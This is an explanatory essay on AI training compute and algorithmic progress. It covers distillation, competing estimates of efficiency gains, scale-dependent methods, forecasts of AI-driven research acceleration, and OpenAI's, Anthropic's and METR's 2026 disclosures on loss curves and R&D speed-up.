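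Training Maverick would have been easy to justify if Behemoth had succeeded. Each token served by Maverick instead of Behemoth saves 2 × (288 − 17) billion FLOP, or 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP. The savings would equal Maverick's training compute after about 4 trillion tokens, or six weeks at a hypothetical rate of 100 billion tokens a day. A lab with a popular flagship therefore has a strong reason to distil it, even though training the flagship for that purpose would make no sense.

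Google's models fit this pattern better. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the smaller models in the series, "Flash size and below", use distillation, as in Gemini 1.5. Google also trained the smaller models in its open family *Gemma 2* (2024) on a large teacher's probabilities. Several students can share one teacher, and if that teacher is a Pro model that Google sells anyway, customers help pay for its training.

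Sharing a teacher's outputs between students requires storing them, which takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size DeepSeek uses, the full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would fill about 256 petabytes at two bytes each. Google keeps only a limited number of the probabilities at each position. Keeping 100 would take about 200 terabytes, plus a record of which tokens they belong to. Google considered the extra storage worthwhile because of how much the smaller models improved.

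Labs' statements from 2026 are broader but less specific. In February, Anthropic wrote that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the leading labs, published a brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), that also gives smaller versions of flagship models as an example of legitimate distillation. These statements are good evidence that the practice is common, but neither Anthropic nor the Forum names a teacher or student model or gives any costs. DeepSeek's account of V4 is more detailed, but it describes specialist teachers, not larger ones.

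### Inferences and a denied rumour

OpenAI's "mini" models are probably distilled, but the public evidence is indirect. Without citing a statement from OpenAI, Epoch AI treats them as distilled and infers from their speed that they could have several times fewer parameters than the originals. It adds that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Successful distillation would produce such a small gap, but good data and a long training run could too. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distilling models. That makes it more likely that OpenAI uses the technique itself, but does not show how it trained any particular model.

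Release dates are even weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models but its frontier 3.5 Pro* reports that in mid-2026 Google released new Flash models while Gemini 3.5 Pro remained unreleased. The smallest of them, 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 54.2 percent on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 49.6 percent for the larger and older Gemini 3 Flash. An unfinished Pro could have taught the new models, as Behemoth taught Maverick, but Google could also have used an older teacher, and Pro may simply have been late.

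A mid-sized model's strength may not mean that a larger model helped train it. Anthropic was rumoured to have improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet with data from the unreleased Opus, but Amodei denied that any larger model was involved. His denial does not rule out a teacher of Sonnet's own size or smaller.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check Amodei's denial, and it may not cover the October 2024 update. But he had little to gain from a false denial, because a secret larger teacher would have strengthened his argument that chips matter. If the denial is true, a lab could train one of the best models of 2024 for a few tens of millions of dollars without a larger teacher, so a large teacher is only one way to get a strong, affordable model. Apple's law would also suggest that a lab doesn't need one if it wants a single good mid-sized model and has no suitable teacher.

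## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

If a lab can train a strong mid-sized model without a larger teacher, much of the model's strength must come from better methods and better data. Researchers disagree widely about how fast such improvements reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. The error bars on published estimates run from 1.1x to 300x a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 guide by the researcher Anson Ho. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls about 10x a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

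Each year's best models use both more compute and better methods than the previous year's, so it is hard to estimate how much of the improvement comes from each.

### Threefold a year in text prediction

For years the standard figure was about 3x a year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training text and scores on standard tests of text prediction. Then they took the Chinchilla formula and let the calendar year multiply a model's parameters and data:

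N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b come from fitting the data. A later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it does. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

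The researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every 8 months, a 2.8x reduction per year. Their 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to a reduction of between 64x and 1.5x per year.

From 2014 to 2023 these savings would compound to about 22,000x. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in that time, so it contributed more to progress than algorithms did. But Ho and colleagues did not see a saving of even 10,000x between actual models in their data, and they warned that some innovations might help large models more than small ones.

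The formula also treats all labs in a given year as having equally good methods. If the labs with the largest budgets also have the best methods, gains from better methods can be wrongly attributed to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

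### Sixfold a year on benchmarks

Predicting text is a rough guide to reasoning or programming, and benchmarks for those skills rarely last long enough to show a trend, because models soon score close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They gave each model a capability S and each benchmark a difficulty H and a slope α, and fitted them all together:

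score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(S − H)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can compare even two models that have no benchmark in common. It assigns a capability of 1.60 to GPT-4, 1.77 to GPT-4o and 2.65 to GPT-5.

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

S = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta had trained each generation with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is then

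e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in total, so by this estimate roughly half of the improvement would have happened without growth in training compute.

The answer depends heavily on which models supply k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

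The low value for Llama 3.1 leads to such a high estimate because, if extra compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress. The researchers could not explain that value. They also got 9x a year when they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

Reasoning models complicate the estimate further. Every model that set a new capability record after September 2024 was a reasoning model. These models use much more compute to answer each question, but the formula counts only training compute, so some of the apparent saving may be compute that labs have moved from training to use.

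### Faster still for followers

Neither estimate was designed to measure how quickly a lab can match a model that already exists. A lab that is catching up may be able to train on the leader's outputs, and it knows the goal is achievable. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an estimate of this catch-up progress, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

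Its author used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, the author selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median reduction in compute was 16x a year. An average weighted by the author's judgment gave 57x, which the author rounded to 60x. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2x, based on two models released five weeks apart, to an implausible 30,000x. The author forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

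A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the result was due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any competent successor would look like a huge advance. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

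The author removed both models and repeated the calculation. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, while the median stayed at 16x. Savings were 17x to 26x at three score levels that neither model had affected. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, though the drop still suggests that the average is fragile. The critic also said that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Still, both agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up.

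The median is more believable because a few extreme slopes barely affect it. Even so, it describes the compute a follower needs rather than the total used by the field. When a distilled model reaches a score with little compute, the estimate includes the saving but leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

### How long a tenfold lead lasts

Suppose a leader trains a model with ten times as much compute as a follower can afford. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can match that model after

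12 × ln(10) / ln(g) months

| Yearly saving | Where the figure comes from | Months to match the leader's model |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 25 |
| 6x | Capability across benchmarks | 15 |
| 16x | Catch-up, median | 10 |
| 60x | Catch-up, weighted average | 7 |

The calculation assumes that the follower gets every improvement immediately, that each works as well with little compute as with a lot, that the follower's compute stays constant, and that training takes no time. If the follower learns of new methods six months late, the wait in every row is six months longer. Growth in its compute shortens the wait. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a follower whose compute also grows 4x a year would need about 11 months instead of 25.

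The times in the table are for reaching a fixed target. By the time a follower reaches it, a leader that keeps its tenfold advantage will have a better model, as in Amodei's example. The 3x and 6x rows are the better guide for a follower that relies on published methods, and the lower rows are the better guide for one that can also learn from the leader's model. Even at the slowest rate, 3x a year, the compute needed to match a given capability falls 243-fold in five years.

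### Gains that grow with scale

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that improvements work equally well with any amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) while looking for the source of the 22,000-fold gain.

They first changed one component of a small model at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the way the network represents a token's position, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components saved less than 2x. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7x over the designs in use before 2017, but a model with all of the modern components saved only 7.9x. Multiplying that by published estimates of 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens brings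 the total to 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale explains most of the rest. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which was standard before it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss that small models can reach, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss that requires larger models.

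A growing advantage like this follows from a difference in the exponents of two scaling laws. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as a/C^p with the old method and as b/C^q with the new one, where q is larger than p. To match a new-method model trained with compute C, the old method needs (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p). Dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

multiplier = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

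If p were 0.08 and q were 0.10, the multiplier would be proportional to C^0.25. A method with a 2x multiplier at 10^19 FLOP would have an 11x multiplier at 10^22 FLOP, without any change to the method. If p and q were equal, the multiplier would be the same at every scale.

Correcting OpenAI's early scaling advice also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. DeepMind later increased model size and training text equally with Chinchilla. The two approaches differ little for small models but lead to very different designs for large ones.

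The gains since the LSTM, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (the paper's figure for a typical notable model of 2023), break down as follows.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6x |
| Together | about 3,360x |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research might have reduced the compute needed by only about 20x, less than the 32x gain from Moore's law. A developer with little compute has therefore gained much less from new algorithms than the yearly averages suggest.

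Measured algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline, so a fast historical trend can continue even when nobody discovers anything new. If a lab trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute and changed nothing else, its algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x.

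The exact multipliers are uncertain. The LSTMs in these experiments had at most about 20 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers around five orders of magnitude of compute, so a slightly different exponent would change the 352x figure considerably. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the paper may understate the role of scale, because other researchers have found that the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute and have estimated it at 7x to 20x, compared with the 2x assumed in the paper. Those larger estimates would fit DeepSeek's experience with V3.

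A public competition provides a small-scale check on how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed. Entrants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible, always on the same text and eight H100 chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found that they had cut the compute needed about 30-fold. He averaged this over the seven years since GPT-2 to get a 1.6x reduction per year. The entrants made the gains in about two years of competition, but they used ideas from the whole period, and some of their tricks probably don't work on larger models. Most of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and very little came from using the chips more efficiently.

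### How labs probably measure progress

If scale inflates the historical figures, it might also inflate the labs' own. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the effect is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he guessed that companies compare each new model with their previous generation, and he illustrated the calculation with invented numbers.

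1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The saving is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3x.
3. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that one, the saving is 2.5x.

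The bias is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, whereas a comparison of today's models with an LSTM spans more than a decade of compute growth. Davidson's reasoning is sound if companies measure progress this way, but he was guessing, and he urged them to publish the data.

Even a modest difference matters to a follower. If 3.3x and 2.5x were yearly rates, a follower with little compute that got only the lower rate would need 30 months instead of 23 to make up a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Scale-dependent improvements therefore help preserve a lead in compute, though followers can still catch up with older models.

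### Data or models?

At 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found that hard to believe, since the two models' designs are fairly similar. Part of the explanation may be that "algorithmic progress" includes better training data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He counted even the success of reinforcement learning (RL) as partly a data breakthrough, because RL has to start from a model that can already solve some problems.

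In September 2026, two researchers tested the idea by separating progress in training recipes from progress in data. They chose one openly published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. The researchers then evaluated the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

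At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by 12.0x over the six years (1.51x a year), and better models cut it by 3.7x (1.24x a year). Data therefore mattered more in this test, but the two gains can't simply be multiplied together, which would give 44x. When the researchers changed both at once, the compute needed fell by only about 15x, or 1.57x a year.

The result may not apply to frontier models. Useless text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity. A large model can absorb a much wider range of text, and a lab that filters too strictly has to repeat what remains. Forethought cites work in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Model improvements may matter more at the frontier, because many of them keep very large training runs stable, a benefit the experiment does not measure.

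It is unclear how much of the data gain depends on larger models. The data sets were mostly selections from the same web pages, and the researchers did not study text written by models, so the 12.0x does not measure the benefit of training on a larger model's writing. For the newer collections, developers filtered pages with a small classifier trained to predict which ones would improve a model. The classifier takes little compute to run, but it may have learned from a larger model's judgments.

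There is better evidence that handling text more sensibly saves a lot of compute. Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on one common-sense test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text. He believed OpenAI had used 100 billion. Gundlach points out that OpenAI probably repeated the same text many times, which is inefficient. He guesses that better text alone, at a fixed size, saved 2x to 4x in that period. A developer could have achieved the rest of the saving without a larger model, by collecting more text and repeating it less.

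Karpathy has since cut the cost of matching GPT-2 on a broader set of tests from about $43,000 to $73, or roughly 600-fold in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes attributed 6x of this to cheaper hardware, 5x to better learning algorithms, 2.5x to more efficient use of the chips and 8x to better data. Excluding hardware, these gains multiply to 100x, or 1.9x a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the total is a useful check on the larger estimates, at least for small models.

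Synthetic data and distillation can save much more compute for a developer following the leaders. DistilBERT, an early distilled model cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. But learning from stronger models cannot fully explain rapid progress, because the sixfold estimate excludes models known to be distilled, and the competition with fixed text also shows steady gains.

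### Does finding better algorithms take compute?

The savings discussed so far don't count the compute used to find a new method. If finding one takes a lot of compute, then training runs that use little compute still depend on large compute budgets for earlier research, and a slowdown in chip supply would also slow algorithmic progress.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much this could matter. Their measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

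Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The first equation makes ability depend on effective compute. In the second, more experiments bring faster progress, to a degree set by λ, while β makes each further proportional gain harder than the last. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, experiments have to grow fast enough to offset this, which gives

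growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Suppose λ/β is 1 and all of a lab's research compute grows fourfold a year. Algorithms then also improve fourfold a year, so effective compute grows 16-fold. If compute growth slows to twofold, algorithmic progress also slows to twofold, and effective compute grows only fourfold. In the model, this halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents would then reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than under the old trend.

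In a check on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, time horizons rose with training compute at similar rates, which supports the first equation. The check does not test the more contentious assumption in the second equation, that experiment compute is the only thing that limits research, so the forecast is best read as a consequence of that assumption.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L, by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α. If α is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour alone has the same effect as a tenfold increase in both labour and experiments. In the main model, the extra labour would have no effect. AI systems could supply that labour, and some researchers expect them to improve AI so quickly that progress would keep accelerating with no additional chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

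Whether more or better researchers can make up for fewer large experiments depends partly on how much they can learn from small ones. In 2019, researchers tested multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, mainly on small models that were not short of memory, so its value was hard to see. It became important once models had grown. Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, concluded that labs with more compute have an advantage in both finding and using such methods. Forethought adds that scale makes them easier to notice, because even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin with the amount of compute used today.

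Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed as full-sized runs became rarer. Josephson granted the point but noted that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s. Davidson's reply weakens the case for frontier-sized experiments more than the case for compute in general. A lab may not need to test every idea at full size, but it may still need far more chips than a university has.

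Nobody has measured how well AI labour can replace experiments at a frontier lab. In October 2026 Karthik Tadepalli explored this question with simulations in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using recent trends and fixed amounts of compute and human labour. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the simulations. How fast algorithmic efficiency improves was a larger source of uncertainty than all the others combined.

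## What the leading labs disclose about their compute

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from outsiders, who have to guess how much compute the leading labs use. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their own figures, and Anthropic showed others to METR in confidence. The public figures are more about how good the models are than about the compute behind them.

### Under 10^26

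On 4 December, McCandlish stated that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP. His statement accompanied a longer post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led OpenAI's early work on scaling laws. Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published Anthropic's pretraining losses for the first time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both posts, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.

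The limit of 10^26 FLOP is still 30 times the training compute of DeepSeek's V3. At 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, a run of that size would take 69 million GPU-hours and cost $139 million at the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek assumed. McCandlish said that many Claude models had used considerably less compute, but even a tenth of the limit would be three times what V3 used.

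The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN cited. It is less clear how to count a model that learned from another one. If Anthropic trained a smaller Claude on a larger one's outputs, the smaller model's total might not include the compute for the larger one. McCandlish did not name the models that exceeded the limit, and readers cannot infer the company's total compute from a limit on single runs.

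Vladimir Nesov, who had pointed out the word "most", guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. His guesses are compatible with McCandlish's claim that some of the smaller runs advanced the frontier, because an Opus model could have led the field for a while before Mythos appeared. But Nesov is an outsider, and he had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at least three times too high if his later guess is right.

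He also guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Amodei had announced on 30 November that the company would postpone that run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the guess is roughly right, Anthropic still expects much larger runs to be worth their cost.

### Two loss curves

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the losses of OpenAI's models two weeks earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the many methods used in AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wanted labs to compare how well their models predict text and to agree on common limits.

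OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. It reported log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, meaning that they typically assigned the right next token probabilities of 37 and 40 percent, respectively. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, or 47 percent, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November reached 0.732, or 48 percent.

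Most of this improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Anthropic's loss curve also steepens, but less. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, its models' loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or 0.020 a year. By November its best internal model had reached 0.225, a fall of 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. Among released models, the loss fell only to 0.237 over those months, close to the earlier rate. Anthropic's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the labs use different test text and split it into tokens differently, but each lab's recent pace can be compared with its own past.

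### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

Steadily growing training runs cannot explain the change. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier models grew 4 to 5 times a year, though it has little data after early 2025. Suppose that fourfold growth alone produced OpenAI's earlier decline of 0.022 a year, and that the loss falls by a fixed amount each time compute quadruples. A decline seven times as fast would then need compute to grow by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, every year, and no company could buy that many chips.

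A sudden increase after a long pause is more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, except for the larger GPT-4.5. If he is right, the pause needs explaining as much as the increase does.

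gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers an explanation that covers both. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, gw writes. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the technical problems solved, OpenAI could apply its accumulated improvements and quickly scale up on chips it had acquired in the meantime. gw did not claim that this was certainly true, but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation and criticised its analysis for omitting it.

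Better algorithms are part of the explanation, and they may also have started to arrive faster. Nesov thinks new pretraining methods gave Anthropic about a threefold gain in effective compute in 2026. Labs now use AI heavily in research, so it may have helped find such methods. But if AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic's loss should probably have accelerated by a similar factor, because its researchers use AI heavily too. Anthropic's pace only doubled, which makes a cause specific to OpenAI, such as the delayed pretraining work, more likely.

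Part of the change could also come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that this might account for the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, but suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, so it needs fewer tokens for the same text. If it needed 5 percent fewer, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.958 instead of 0.91, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. This could hide real progress early in the curve, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

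The choice of test text matters as well. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous things labs adjust. If a lab raises this share, its model will probably predict the lab's own code better, even if it improves less at other things. Raschka also wished OpenAI had plotted its losses against training compute instead of dates, which would have shown directly how much larger runs contributed. Without that plot, delayed scaling combined with better methods is the most convincing explanation, but nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

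### GPT-4.5 against o3

A lower pretraining loss does not always mean a more capable model. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale using the method Ho, Denain and colleagues proposed. The table uses the scores that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its own lab's test | Capability index |
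|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as customers get them, so small differences between the companies mean little.

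OpenAI improved on GPT-4o in two ways. For GPT-4.5, it built a larger model, which lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the index by 10 points. For o1 and o3, it used RL and longer reasoning before each answer, which raised the index by 22 points in total but left the loss almost unchanged. o3 therefore scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though it predicts text less accurately. The pattern is similar but smaller for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have equal losses but index scores more than 10 points apart.

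The comparison is evidence against judging a model by the size of its pretraining run. It is much weaker evidence that compute has stopped mattering, because RL and long answers also use compute. It also doesn't show which approach gained more per FLOP, since OpenAI's chart leaves out training compute. Giving GPT-4.5 the same RL as o3 would have been a fairer test of the larger base model.

The newest models combine advances in pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). GPT-6.2 Astra has a far lower loss than o3 and scores 27 points higher. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge, which would explain why labs returned to pretraining after two years of rapid gains from RL. But the same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability. METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly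 as much as its improvements in loss in 2026.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Before either company published its curve, METR had seen much more of Anthropic's data than the public had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it internal figures on pretraining, RL, the training compute used for each, and unreleased models' benchmark scores. In return, Anthropic could redact confidential information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

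Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

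Doubling the overall pace takes more than doubling the pace of research if training compute grows no faster. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Measured in doublings, growth in effective compute is growth in training compute plus growth in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose effective compute normally doubles three times a year, twice from better algorithms and once from larger training runs. Twice that pace is six doublings a year. If larger runs still supply only one, algorithms must supply five, or 2.5 times as many as before. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.

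If researchers and experiments matter equally, as in Whitfill and colleagues' example, and experiments keep growing at their old rate, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires researchers to become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra suspects the real figure is closer to 10, because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12. An earlier outside analysis, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

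#### Was it really AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It apparently did not rule out growth in the compute used for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to run more experiments, because each idea still has to be tested. He uses the relation

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

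If AI makes labour K times as productive and the lab raises research compute K-fold to match, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 percent of that gain and compute for 45 percent. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this split attributes 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats a researcher's comment to METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The comment supports the idea that experiments had become more valuable. But the calculation assumes that a lab can keep buying compute at a constant price. If each doubling made extra compute about 2.5 times as expensive, the lab would buy less of it, and AI's share would return to about 80 percent. Tadepalli's argument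 is a good reason to doubt METR's attribution, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic did.

nostalgebraist questions the acceleration from another direction. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, notes that progress at the frontier had already doubled its pace in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's own pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may simply have benefited from large-scale RL a year or more after its rival. In that case each company has had one acceleration, and there's no need to credit AI researchers with Anthropic's.

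Epoch AI also dates the first acceleration to 2024, when its index began to rise 90 percent faster as labs turned to RL. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, perhaps because recent RL had not focused on such conditions. Anthropic's acceleration may also depend on which tasks are tested. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos gained about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's public index. He suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks.

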